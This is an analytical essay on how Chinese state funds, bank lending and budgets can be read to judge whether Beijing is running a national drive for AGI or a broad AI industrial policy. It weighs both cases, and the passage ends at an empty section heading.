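# What state funds and budgets reveal about a rival's AGI priority: the case of China

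## How state money reaches Chinese AI and chips, and what the figures count

Governments rarely publish their plans for advanced AI in full, so analysts use budgets, investment fund registrations and reports of bank lending to judge how hard a rival state is pushing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, though definitions vary. Nearly all of this work concerns China, where state money reaches companies through many channels besides the budget.

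The highest level of state priority is a crash programme, which puts exceptional money and priority behind one technical goal on a short deadline, as the United States did with the atomic bomb during the Second World War. At a much lower level, a government may favour AI as one promising industry among several and support it with the tools it used before for solar panels and electric cars. Either policy would involve large sums labelled "AI".

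The National AI Industry Investment Fund, worth 60 billion yuan (about $8.2 billion), illustrates the problem. Leia Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* dates the fund to January 2025, days after Washington tightened its export controls on chips. An analyst who suspects an AGI drive could cite the fund as some evidence, since two national ministries created it for AI alone, under foreign pressure, and its remit includes computing power and algorithms, which developers of frontier models (those at or near the most capable level of their time) need above all.

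The fund's terms suggest otherwise. According to Zhang's *China's National AI Fund Signals Strategic Shift from Chip Support* (2025), it will run for 13 years and invest early and in small companies, and it covers data and everyday applications as well as computing power and algorithms. The ministry official who presented it emphasised "embodied intelligence", meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Spread evenly, its 60 billion yuan comes to about 4.6 billion a year. By comparison, researchers led by an economist at Renmin University forecast that the big Chinese technology companies and the three telecoms operators would invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025 alone, according to China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025). A government that wants AGI could still start with robots and small firms, and the 60 billion yuan figure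 does not show which of the two policies China is following. Official statements have added little since. On 19 October 2026 an industry ministry official, Wei Wei, announced that the fund had invested in a batch of projects, according to Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026). He named neither the companies nor the sums, as a commentary on Sina, *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), pointed out.

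### The channels

China Banking News divides the financing of Chinese AI into company investment, the budget, bank lending, and equity (the purchase of shares in companies). A finer division is useful because the state controls some of these flows directly and others hardly at all, and publishes much more about some than others.

The central science budget is the easiest state funding to see. For 2026 it is 426.42 billion yuan, up 10 per cent, compared with 5.5 per cent for central spending as a whole (Wang Keju, *Sci-tech spending to rise 10% this year*, 2026). It has no separate line for AI. CSIS, a Washington think tank, notes that the 2025 budget report divided central spending into only a handful of categories, one of which was science and technology. MERICS, a German institute for research on China, warns that the central figure also excludes local budgets. The Henan government's *China's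 fiscal expenditure to reach record high in 2026* (2026) gives the finance minister's larger figure for 2026, nearly 1.3 trillion yuan of fiscal support for science and technology, which presumably includes local spending.

A national fund pools money from the state and from state-owned banks and companies, then uses it to buy shares in companies. If those companies do well, the money comes back, so putting a yuan in a fund is not the same as spending a yuan of the budget on a research grant.

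Local governments run funds of the same type in far greater numbers. These government guidance funds are state-backed investment funds meant to draw other capital into sectors the state favours. The 2026 trial rules on where such funds may invest, *关于加强政府投资基金布局规划和投向指导的工作办法（试行）*, class a fund as national only if the State Council, China's cabinet, has approved it and the central treasury has paid into it; a local fund draws on local treasuries. *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, traces the money behind government venture funds to taxes, land sales and contributions from state-owned partners. A local fund's size is a poor guide to how much the local government pays in. Guangzhou and its districts may supply at most 40 per cent of the city's 20-billion-yuan AI fund, or 8 billion yuan, according to Macao News' *Guangzhou launches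 20-billion yuan fund to become global AI leader*. The city wants a return of at least 4 per cent a year.

Local borrowing outside the headline budget is harder to follow. Local governments own companies, called local government financing vehicles (LGFVs), that borrow and invest on their behalf. They also issue special-purpose bonds, which are tied to particular projects and left out of the headline deficit. A city can finance a data-centre park with either, and the cost need not appear in any science budget.

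State banks lend far more to technology companies than the state funds invest. The central bank encourages this through relending, which gives commercial banks cheap funding for approved kinds of loans. Xinhua's *China ramps up financial support for tech innovation* puts this programme at 1.2 trillion yuan, at 1.25 per cent interest. Policy banks such as China Development Bank lend directly for government aims. Because companies have to repay the loans, the state's help consists of the interest discount and the risk the bank takes on, which is a small part of the amount lent. The small and medium-sized "tech" borrowers also include many firms that have nothing to do with AI.

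Ministries, city governments, the armed forces and state-owned companies also buy AI products and services. These purchases give developers revenue, and sometimes data, without any fund taking a stake. The money mostly pays for working products, such as a chatbot for a government office, and only indirectly for the research behind the next model.

Tax breaks reduce what the state collects, so counts of state spending miss them. Leia Wang names tax preferences among the reasons the published size of China's main chip fund understates the state's support for chips.

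The last source is outside capital that follows state money. Officials rely heavily on it but have had to encourage it. The measures described in Zhao (2025), *Expand Financing Support to Science and Technology Enterprises*, a *People's Daily* account of a press conference, respond to Chinese investors' reluctance to back small, risky technology firms. Much of this capital is not private. According to Leia Wang, state-owned capital made up 82 per cent of new contributions in 2024 from limited partners, the investors who put money into a venture fund without running it. Yue (2026), *Stricter Rules, State Capital Are Rewiring China's Venture Ecosystem*, reports that new regulation has since pushed out weaker private fund managers and made state funds more dominant. So when a state fund reports that it has "attracted" outside money, that money may come from a state-linked investor, meaning a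 fund, bank or company that the state owns or controls, even if it invests on commercial terms.

### The three national funds

The oldest and largest of these funds is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. It holds stakes along the whole chip supply chain, from manufacturers such as SMIC and the memory maker YMTC to suppliers of equipment and materials. Its first phase, in 2014, had registered capital of 138.7 billion yuan, and its second, in 2019, had 204 billion, according to Reuters' *China sets up third fund with US$47.5bil to boost semiconductor sector* (2024). The third, established on 24 May 2024, has 344 billion yuan, slightly more than the first two combined.

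The 344 billion yuan comes from 19 shareholders. TechNode (2024) lists the finance ministry with 17.4 per cent and China Development Bank's investment arm with 10.5 per cent. The six largest state-owned commercial banks pledged a combined 114 billion yuan, or 33.14 per cent, according to MNI's *China Establishes National Fund For Integrated Circuit* (2024). Industry observers cited in China Banking News' *State-owned banks invest in microchip fund* saw the banks' arrival as a major change from the earlier phases. CITIC Securities puts the share of local state-owned companies, from Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen, Guangzhou and Guangdong province, at a further 27.62 per cent. The finance ministry's share is therefore about 60 billion yuan. The rest is state-linked money, but some of it would otherwise have gone into ordinary bank business or local projects. Counting all 344 billion as central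 government spending overstates the cost to the treasury almost sixfold.

The Big Fund's third phase alone roughly matches the $52.7 billion that the US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 appropriated for semiconductors. Leia Wang, who draws this comparison, cautions against relying on it because the Act is a finite package of grants and tax credits, while the Big Fund buys shares and operates among many other subsidies. The Chinese state may recover its investment years later, with a profit or a loss, whereas American taxpayers bear the full cost of a grant.

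The national AI fund is an offshoot of the Big Fund. It has 60.06 billion yuan in registered capital and two partners, the Big Fund's third phase and a management firm under a Shanghai state asset manager, according to The Standard's *60b yuan AI giant up and running*. Zhang describes the third phase as the only limited partner, contributing the full 60 billion, and names the manager as Guozhi Investment. The 60 billion is already part of the third phase's 344 billion, so adding the two counts it twice, and the AI fund brought in almost no new money. Eight months after shareholders signed up to a chip fund, the state set aside about a sixth of the capital they had pledged for AI. The accounts are equally consistent with urgency, since the state diverted money from chips even though they are scarce in China, and with a routine allocation within a single industrial policy for hardware and software.

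The newest and broadest of the three is the national venture capital guidance fund, which the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, launched with the finance ministry on 26 December 2025. Ouyang (2025) reports in *State VC fund primed to back future sectors* that the central government supplies the entire top tier, 100 billion yuan. The fund has a life of 20 years, which a launch summary carried by the brokerage Webull divides into ten for investing and ten for selling the stakes. At least 70 per cent of the money is to go to seed-stage or early-stage companies. Xinhua's *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation* (2025) lists AI as one of seven fields covered by the first preliminary deals, alongside integrated circuits, quantum technology, biomedicine, brain-computer interfaces, aerospace and future energy.

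The money moves down through three tiers. The national company puts capital into three regional funds, for the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei area, the Yangtze River Delta and the Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area. Their managers are, respectively, CICC Capital, SDIC Unity Capital and Shenzhen Capital Group, according to China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025). The regional funds invest in some companies directly and in sub-funds, which will eventually number more than 600. Ouyang adds that a regional fund may never be the largest investor in a sub-fund and that the average sub-fund may not exceed 1 billion yuan. Rules like these spread money over many young firms. They suit a programme for start-ups much better than the training of a frontier model, which needs large sums in one place.

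Sources disagree on the size of the three regional funds. China Daily reports more than 50 billion yuan each, while Ouyang, citing the same official, reports more than 50 billion in total. A few days before the launch, GMT8 Press' *The establishment of three sub-funds of the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund* (2025) reported the amounts in the company register as 29.646, 47.1 and 45.05 billion yuan, or about 122 billion in total. The register is the most trustworthy source because it records what the partners signed for. Its total rules out 50 billion, unless officials meant that figure only as a minimum, and is below the 150 billion implied by China Daily's figure.

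### The stages of a yuan

Much of this confusion comes from comparing money at different stages. First an official announces a target. Then investors commit capital, meaning they promise it to a fund, often years before they pay it in. Once they have paid, the fund invests the money in a company, which spends it on chips, researchers or something else. Headline figures are usually targets or commitments.

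In March 2025 the head of the NDRC promised a state-backed venture fund that would bring in $138 billion, about 1 trillion yuan, over 20 years from local governments and private firms. GZERO Media's *China announces a state-backed AI fund* called it an AI fund, although AI was only one of its fields and the fund did not yet exist. When the fund launched nine months later, *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology* (Zhu, 2025) again led with the 1 trillion yuan and gave the government's 100 billion further down. Officials hoped others would contribute the remaining 900 billion.

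| Stage | What has happened | The venture fund |
|---|---|---|
| Announced target | An official has named a sum to raise | 1 trillion yuan over 20 years |
| Committed | Investors have signed up for shares | 100 billion yuan at the national level; about 122 billion in the regional funds, partly the same money |
| Paid in | Investors have transferred cash | First payment in the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei fund reported in March 2026 |
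| Invested | A fund has bought a stake in a company | More than 25 deals by the sub-funds, in Leia Wang's count |
| Spent | The company has bought chips or paid staff | Recorded, if anywhere, in the companies' own accounts |

Targets of this sort are common. In March 2026 the NDRC announced a national fund for mergers and acquisitions that would "guide and leverage" more than 1 trillion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China to set up national M&A fund to support venture capital investment* (2026). Reported figures also tend to include the full value of every project the state has supported. The NDRC linked a 500 billion yuan financing instrument to more than 2,300 projects worth about 7 trillion yuan, according to China Daily's *New financial tool spurs tech projects* (2025). The projects, which include urban renewal, are worth fourteen times the state's outlay.

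Commitments to guidance funds are firmer than the funds' fundraising targets, but much smaller. The most widely used total for these funds, 7.7 trillion yuan at the end of 2024, is the combined registered capital of 2,178 funds. Leia Wang explains in a footnote that it therefore measures commitments. After she excludes funds for public-private infrastructure, the remaining 2,023 have commitments of 6.44 trillion yuan, about 62 per cent of their 10.39 trillion target. The share investors had actually paid was at most the same.

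Paid-in capital is the first stage at which cash moves, and outsiders often cannot see it clearly. Three days after the Big Fund's third phase was set up, Reuters cited Tianyancha, a commercial database of company records, for a figure of 60 billion yuan in "paid-in capital" from the finance ministry. That equals the ministry's entire commitment, 17.4 per cent of the fund's 344 billion yuan. The ministry may have transferred it all at once, but it seems at least as likely that the figure was the promised amount, mislabelled. The ministry did not immediately reply to Reuters' request for comment.

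Adding up the sizes of the fund's three tiers would count the treasury's contribution up to three times, because central money makes up part of the 122 billion yuan in the regional funds, and part of that will be counted again in the size of each sub-fund. The money also takes time to move down the tiers. The 49 sub-funds and 27 companies or projects at the launch ceremony had signed statements of intent, which don't oblige anyone to pay. By March 2026, a year after the first announcement, the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei fund had signed contracts with four sub-funds and one company project and made its first payment, according to GMT8 Press' *Deepening the linkage of national-level funds, Tianjin landed the first batch* (2026).

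The last stage, when the company spends the money, matters most for AGI and leaves the fewest public traces. Once a state fund has bought shares in an AI developer, its money mixes with the rest of the company's cash. The developer may use it to buy compute (the processing power used to train and run models), hire salespeople or pay off debt. State money may also replace private money that the company would have raised anyway, in which case the state has paid for the chips on paper without changing how many the company buys.

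## The case that the money shows a national drive for AGI

Some analysts believe that China's leaders already treat AGI as a national goal, and that many of the funds, institutes and loans labelled "AI" serve it. Most of this case comes from two groups of writings. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson 2025), published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, traces the goal through party and government documents. At Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), William Hannas, formerly the CIA's senior expert on Chinese open sources, and his co-authors have followed the state institutes that work on AGI.

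Neither Johnson nor CSET relies mainly on budgets. Johnson gives almost no sums, and CSET gives few. The financial part of the case is clearer in a debate that ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, staged in early 2025 between a "Believer" in a Chinese race to AGI and a "Skeptic". ChinaTalk judged the Skeptic the winner, but it gave the Believer more figures than Johnson or CSET offers.

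The argument has six premises, each marked in brackets as either a claim about money or one that rests on documents and speeches.

### 1. China's leaders have adopted AGI as a goal (documents and speeches)

In Johnson's view, AGI had become part of China's national planning, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035, by August 2025, when the State Council issued its "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy. Johnson's account starts with the State Council's 2017 AI plan, whose research targets include models and theory for "general artificial intelligence". In 2018 Xi Jinping urged scientists to enter uncharted areas of AI. In 2023 Beijing's city government issued measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI", and Inner Mongolia and Anhui held AGI competitions. In April 2025 Shanghai published a list of AGI subfields, and Xi told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity" in AI.

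Much of this case depends on one Chinese term, 通用人工智能, which can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI". *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges this ambiguity. The Politburo used the term in spring 2023, but ChinaTalk's Skeptic points out that a *People's Daily* commentary soon explained it as AI that can do several tasks. Johnson quotes the term from the 2017 plan, but then writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using it. None of the phrases he quotes from the AI+ plan contains it.

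The evidence became stronger in March 2026, when the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, committed the state to "explore" paths to 通用人工智能. Qian (2026), in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, points out that the same passage lists general-purpose large models separately, so the more modest translation, "general-purpose AI", no longer fits well. Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* describes this as the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document. If so, Johnson's claim that AGI had entered national planning by the previous August was premature. Exploring a path is also a weak commitment, and Johanna Costigan, a contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), observes that the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, left AGI out.

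### 2. Spreading AI through the economy serves the same goal (documents and speeches)

Johnson disputes critics' common argument that Beijing's enthusiasm for applications proves it isn't chasing AGI. He describes frontier research and wide deployment as "two inseparable pillars." In his account, deployment earns revenue and political legitimacy, while breakthroughs give the party control over technology it would otherwise have to import.

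In CSET's more technical version of this argument, an AI system that works in factories and streets learns from what happens there, so deployment is itself a form of research. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) conclude in *China's Embodied AI* that influential Chinese scientists and policymakers see "no contradiction" between practical applications and AGI. Qian describes state-backed laboratories that use the AI+ policy to justify AGI research. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, for example, used the language of the state's adoption targets to present a system that feeds its own experience back into model training. The institute says the system discovered more than 100 neural network designs in two days.

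If this is right, part of the subsidy for factory software is in effect AGI spending, and the wide spread of Chinese AI money is no longer evidence against a national drive. The Skeptic reads the same policy as "AI + literally anything but AGI". A bigger difficulty is that the premise makes the view impossible to test with most financial evidence, because leaders who wanted only more productive factories would pay the same subsidies.

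### 3. State institutes are pursuing AGI by routes other than language models (documents and speeches)

Hannas, Chang and Chou (2025) report in *Wuhan's AI Development* that what they call China's two largest state-funded AGI research blocs both work in one development zone in Wuhan. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation (CASIA) and the academy's university lead the first. In May 2021, CASIA announced a "general artificial intelligence platform" for the city with Huawei and the zone's authorities. Its local offshoot, Wuhan AI Research, opened that December with plans for 200 researchers and works on Zidong Taichu, a large model that handles text, images and sound.

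The second bloc joins Peking University, Tsinghua University and the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), founded in 2020. BIGAI's director, Zhu Songchun, is also chief scientist of the Peking University-Wuhan Institute for Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2022. He thinks that enlarging language models cannot produce AGI, and has compared their achievements to climbing Everest when the real goal is the moon. He favours embodied AI that learns from real or simulated surroundings. The Wuhan project is a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society of millions of people that is supposed to help officials govern the city while the AI learns from human behaviour.

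By 2025 the idea of reaching AGI through embodied AI had spread well beyond Wuhan. A grading guide issued through the national standards library in October 2024 puts AGI at the top of its scale for embodied intelligence, and the premier's work report of March 2025 named embodied AI among the technologies to develop. CSET considers this approach a serious alternative to the American focus on ever larger language models. Zhu's slogan is "small data, big tasks", and Qian suggests that a shortage of computing power gives Chinese researchers a reason to prefer such theories. A country taking this route could make AGI a high priority and still spend little on the huge chip clusters that outsiders look for.

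Hannas and his co-authors concede in their December study that embodiment will not automatically lead to AGI and may simply produce more useful robots. MERICS treats China's recent work on embodiment as an experiment in spreading AI, and notes that Chinese robot makers still rely on Nvidia's technology.

### 4. Public money pays for those institutes (money)

Some state money certainly goes to AGI research. According to Johnson, Beijing's city government and the national ministries of science and education backed BIGAI. The amount is harder to establish. The Wuhan study describes the institutes' backers, buildings and computers but gives no figure for their public funding. Its notes do cite a *Newsweek* report that Zhu received $30 million in government grants during his earlier career in the United States.

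Hannas and colleagues cite a January 2025 funding guide from the National Natural Science Foundation, China's main funder of basic research, as direct evidence that the state backs the social simulator. The passage they quote invites proposals for realistic simulations with many interacting agents, but does not mention Wuhan or its institutes. They call the document the foundation's AGI guide, but its title, as their later study translates it, refers to "Explainable, Generalizable Next-Generation AI". The guide gives the premise some support because it shows that the foundation was willing to fund this kind of research, but it does not show that Wuhan received a grant.

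The nearest thing to a figure for state spending on AGI comes from *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), by the American threat-intelligence company Recorded Future. The education ministry and the Chinese Academy of Sciences supervise nearly half of China's state key laboratories and budgeted 2.4 billion yuan for research there. If every laboratory received the same amount, those in information and communications technology would get 29 per cent, or about 0.7 billion yuan. That field is much wider than AGI, and the equal split is an assumption.

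Local governments add their own money. Anhui offered multimillion-dollar subsidies to some competition winners who brought their projects to the province. Beijing's February 2025 plan for embodied AI mentions 100 billion yuan, but this is the hoped-for value of the industry, not a budget.

The Skeptic answers that the state has paid for AGI-like research before without concentrating on it, since the AI "megaproject" that followed the 2017 plan spread about $300 million across dozens of small projects.

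### 5. Since 2025 the state has put far larger sums behind AI (money)

The Believer's strongest evidence is the Bank of China's promise in January 2025 to provide the AI industry with 1 trillion yuan over five years through loans, equity, bonds, insurance and leasing. The head of China Mobile, the chief executive of the model developer Zhipu and the director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory presided over the launch with the bank's chairman, who called large models a strategic pillar of national security and named computing centres as a priority. The Believer also cites the third phase of the Big Fund, and attributes the absence of giant Chinese training clusters to American export controls, arguing that China would build them if it had enough chips.

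The trillion yuan comes to only about $28 billion a year, compared with the $100 billion a year intended for Stargate, the American data-centre venture led by OpenAI. The money also covers robotics, biomanufacturing, new materials and low-altitude aviation. Recorded Future warns that the programme may largely relabel investments that the bank would have made anyway.

The Skeptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but scattered them among small data centres. When the industry ministry invited AGI projects, it asked for centres with 1,024 chips and listed AGI beside the metaverse. However, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society notes in the DigiChina forum that the new five-year plan raises the possibility of "ultra-large" computing clusters, as the Believer would expect. In the same forum, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium reads the plan's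 computing policy as an attempt to stop local governments wasting scarce chips. Both could be true, since a large cluster would serve either a drive for AGI or an effort to reduce waste. Chip supply therefore explains less than the Believer claims, but the Skeptic's evidence on clusters dates from early 2025 and is now old.

### 6. The new five-year plan authorises an exceptional effort (documents and speeches)

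The phrase "extraordinary measures" in the 15th Five-Year Plan sounds like a crash programme. According to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026), China is pledging these measures to support its bid to lead in AI, quantum technology and other advanced fields. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a contributor to the DigiChina forum, counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one.

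According to Trivium China, the phrase appears in the section on technological self-reliance, where the state promises "decisive breakthroughs" in chips, machine tools, high-end instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. The line on exploring AGI appears elsewhere. An article in *Study Times*, the journal of the Central Party School, explained the phrase as new ways of thinking, organising and making policy. Its foreign examples were the US and European chip acts and "Project Genesis", presumably the US government's Genesis Mission, which applies AI to science.

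A defender of the national-drive view can answer that an extraordinary effort on chips is also an effort on AGI, because chips are the main obstacle to Chinese AGI. But the armed forces, carmakers and phone companies need the same chips. Trivium also found no call for massive new subsidies in the documents published with the plan. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China, finds no sharp break with 2024 and 2025 policy and describes the reference to AGI as notable but careful and brief. This premise has the weakest support of the six.

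### What the view predicts for the accounts

Johnson expects more prescriptive targets for computing power and model capability, and new national programmes built around large models, but he attaches no sums to them. Financial predictions therefore have to be inferred from the view itself, and only four of them are of much use.

If China is making a national drive for AGI, state spending on advanced AI should rise faster than spending on other favoured technologies. Growth alone proves little, since spending under an ordinary industrial policy for a fashionable sector also grows. The record before 2025 doesn't support this view. Recorded Future found signs that central spending on AI research fell until about 2023, though it partly attributes the fall to the pandemic and its data have gaps.

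A government in a hurry to train frontier models would stop funding hundreds of small projects and pick a few laboratories, so the number of recipients should fall. ChinaTalk says a radical centralisation of resources is the kind of change that would make it reconsider. But the arguments of the view's supporters imply different spending patterns. If CSET is right that China is deliberately pursuing several routes to AGI, and Johnson is right that deployment is part of the programme, the money should stay widely spread, and the budgets would look much like those of an industrial policy.

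If China has a national drive for AGI, state investors should also be taking stakes in the leading developers and using them to steer research or guarantee funding. Several state-led funds invested in Zhipu in March 2025. A state stake in DeepSeek, which at that time was funded entirely by its parent company, is stronger evidence of such a drive than a stake in a firm that has always sought outside investors.

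Lastly, a state that wanted AGI for its own sake would keep funding a laboratory despite losses and with no prospect of profit, and would protect the officials who approved the payments. Most government funds, like Guangzhou's, are meant to earn a return. Continued funding despite losses is the most telling of the four predictions, but it is also the slowest to check because a long-lived fund can hold a failing company for years before anyone has to record the loss.

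## The case that the money shows broad industrial policy

*Full Stack* (Chan, Smith and colleagues, 2025), published in June 2025 by RAND, an American policy research institute, sets out the opposing view in detail. It describes Chinese industrial policy at every layer of the AI "stack", meaning the chips, data centres, models and applications that build on one another. In his own summary, *China's AI industrial policy*, lead author Kyle Chan (2025) writes that Beijing wants China to lead the world in AI by 2030. He says officials want an industry that can withstand American sanctions and raise productivity in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and are not focused on winning a race to AGI. In the RAND account, private firms produce most of the progress, and the state helps with research, talent, subsidised computing and applications but wastes some of the money.

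Some Chinese companies want AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, called it his company's destination in 2024, and Alibaba's chief executive has given a talk about reaching AGI and going beyond it. A government that wanted AGI quickly would therefore have had willing developers to fund. Yet by the spring of 2026 Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion from funding rounds and its stock market listing, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. This comparison leaves out subsidised computing, which may be worth a good deal to a small developer.

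### Why officials might decline to race

Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, tries to explain why Beijing shows so little interest in AGI when Chinese founders openly discuss it as a goal. Each of his explanations implies a pattern of state spending, though he doesn't work out the budgets.

People in China are less sure than American executives that today's methods will soon lead to AGI, and a finance ministry that shares this doubt has little reason to concentrate its money on one laboratory. Many also expect China to catch up even if the United States builds AGI first. Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent hired from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist, argued at a conference that Chinese teams can quickly copy a proven technique and sometimes surpass the original, as they did with electric cars. If he is right, there is less reason to spend extra money to be first. Officials also seem to regard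 AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, which most benefits the countries that use it well. A state that believes this would fund AI in hospitals, workshops and software firms in every province.

Chan's evidence about officials is indirect. The people he quotes on catching up speak for companies or universities, and he infers the government's outlook largely from its policy documents, which include timetables for adopting AI but not for a sudden leap in what it can do.

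### The AI+ programme

The main evidence for this case is the State Council's AI+ plan of August 2025, which Johnson counts as part of an AGI drive. The plan promotes the use of AI in scientific research, manufacturing, education and health care. Transformer finds no mention of AGI or superintelligence in it, and describes its most urgent aims as boosting the economy and coping with demographic problems. Officials could pursue both without any advance in the most capable models. Chan compares the plan with Internet+, a 2015 programme that pushed businesses and public services online. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, told Transformer that AI+ fits the party's long-standing habit of asking what a technology can do for the party's goals five years ahead.

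Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke write in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China, that they see no signs of a major investment in a "Manhattan-type Project for AGI". They argue that Beijing needs AI adoption to help the economy move away from low-cost exports. They also argue that Beijing had its best opening yet to pursue AGI after Zhipu and DeepSeek released models in 2024 that matched Western ones, but responded by promoting adoption harder.

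That sequence is good evidence for the view, but it is incomplete. The Bank of China's trillion-yuan programme and the national AI fund also date from January 2025, weeks after DeepSeek's V3 model appeared, and both go well beyond adoption. The absence of visible signs is also weaker evidence in a country that publishes so little about its funds. Chan answers that Beijing does not hide its interest in AGI. State-backed institutes in Beijing and Chongqing have the term in their names, and the authorities let company founders talk about it freely. This makes a secret goal less likely, but it doesn't show how much money the institutes receive.

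### Preference or necessity

In the 2026 Brookings article *China is running multiple AI races*, Chan argues that Chinese developers are competing on efficiency and adoption. They redesign models to need less computing and memory, for instance by storing a model's numbers less precisely. They pursue adoption by letting anyone download their models, and they charge for support. They also build AI into physical products such as cars, phones and robots, for which Chinese manufacturers already have the suppliers and factories.

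State money most clearly follows the last of these, embodied AI. The new five-year plan makes it a target industry, and Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April 2026 that it was also a key target of the national venture capital guidance fund. CSET replies that some Chinese scientists regard robots as a route to AGI, which weakens this evidence for broad industrial policy but doesn't remove it. A fund that backs robots as a route to AGI and one that backs them for sales might choose the same companies at first, but the second should lose interest in a laboratory with nothing to sell.

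Chan attributes the Chinese approach partly to policy and partly to shortage, since American export controls and a lack of capital keep developers from competing on computing power. If shortage explains the pattern, his argument is weaker, because the spending shows what China could buy but little about what its leaders wanted. An essay in American Affairs, a US policy journal, warns against assuming that China has merely settled for less than the frontier. Its author suggests that the state sincerely believes the long-term benefits of AI will come from spreading it.

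When Washington relaxed its controls on the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, Beijing limited imports to protect its own chip makers. Chan argues that a government sprinting towards AGI would have let in as many as it could. This decision helps to separate the two explanations better than any of the funding totals do, because protecting chip makers and sprinting towards AGI required opposite choices. It is strong evidence against a crash programme, but weaker evidence against a slower drive for AGI, whose leaders might accept a few years of weaker computing in order to stop depending on a supplier that could cut them off again.

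### What should appear in the accounts

If China is pursuing broad industrial policy, most of the money should go to users of AI and makers of chips, and comparatively little to the laboratories that train the largest models. Subsidies for factory software, robots and local computing centres should make up much of what governments label AI spending. Funding for other favoured industries should grow alongside funding for AI. The US Chamber of Commerce, in its preface to Rhodium Group's *The Next Generation of Chinese Industrial Policy* (2026), describes state intervention as growing broader across the whole Chinese economy. If that is right, a rise in AI funding suggests a special priority only if it outpaces the rise in funding for other industries, such as biotechnology.

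If the money serves broad industrial policy, it should go to many widely scattered recipients. Chinese provinces and cities answer for their own growth, so each has a reason to back local firms, including weak ones. *China's AI Policies* (2026), a survey of rules and organisations up to May of that year, describes a central government that coordinates many separate actors and extends an older digital industrial strategy to AI. Wang reports that nearly a quarter of guidance fund capital went to AI-related firms between 2000 and 2023. Supporters of this view can stress that the rest went elsewhere. A quarter is still a large share for one field, but it may include a lot of ordinary chip making, since Wang places the Big Fund within the AI supply chain.

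If the spending is broad industrial policy, local AI subsidies should also shrink when local governments run short of money. An official who supports AI for growth will weigh it against roads, wages and debt payments, and cut it when revenue from land sales falls. A government that put AGI above everything else would presumably order local officials to protect AI subsidies. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026) finds that tighter local budgets have reduced discretionary subsidies. DiPippo also worked on the *Full Stack* paper.

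Their work also describes a shift from spending towards mandates, which complicates the prediction. If Beijing orders state companies to buy domestic AI chips, the buyers bear the cost and no subsidy appears in any budget. Subsidies would then fall while pressure on the industry grew. So the prediction is a fair test only where AI can be compared with other sectors in the same city, under the same budget pressure.

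### Chips and data centres count for both sides

Spending on chips fits this view well, but supporters of the view can easily overrate it as evidence. In his April testimony, Chan described China's effort to build a self-sufficient chip supply chain as "Manhattan Project-like", but insisted that policymakers' goal for AI was not AGI. An analyst who believes in an AGI drive would expect the same chip programme, just as they would expect the five-year plan's "extraordinary measures".

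China's chip programme began for reasons unrelated to AGI. China set out its plan for leadership in semiconductors in 2014, years before large language models. According to Chan, the programme sped up after two rounds of American restrictions, first those of the first Trump administration, which cut Huawei off from its Taiwanese manufacturer, and then the controls of October 2022 and 2023. The motive for its recent expansion is less clear. The Big Fund's third phase came in May 2024, after both the second round of controls and the release of ChatGPT, so it could be a response to the controls or a pursuit of AGI.

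Counting only spending on AI chips still does not separate support for AGI from broader industrial policy. Huawei expects to make 750,000 of its latest AI chips in 2026, and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, plans 500,000 of its own. Developers need such chips to train new models, but companies need them just as much to run existing models for customers, as AI+ requires. A subsidy to either company therefore supports both uses.

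Knowing who receives the chips would be more informative than knowing how many the state pays for. *Full Stack* criticises China's allocation of AI chips to companies as inefficient, and Chan adds that the national computing network, meant to link data centres in the west of the country with users elsewhere, has suffered from poorly built facilities. One would expect such waste when dozens of local governments build for their own reasons. A crash programme could also waste chips, but probably in a few very large places.

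The new five-year plan's attempt to curb this waste is ambiguous. It encourages businesses to rent computing from cloud providers such as Alibaba and Huawei. According to a contributor to the DigiChina forum, about 28 per cent of potential users in China do so, against roughly 60 per cent in the United States. Moving more of them to the cloud would save money, but it would also give a few companies larger pools of chips, which they could use to train bigger models even if Beijing had not planned it. Spending on chips and data centres therefore should not count as evidence for either view until we know who received the money and how they use the hardware.

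### Whether its supporters have changed their minds

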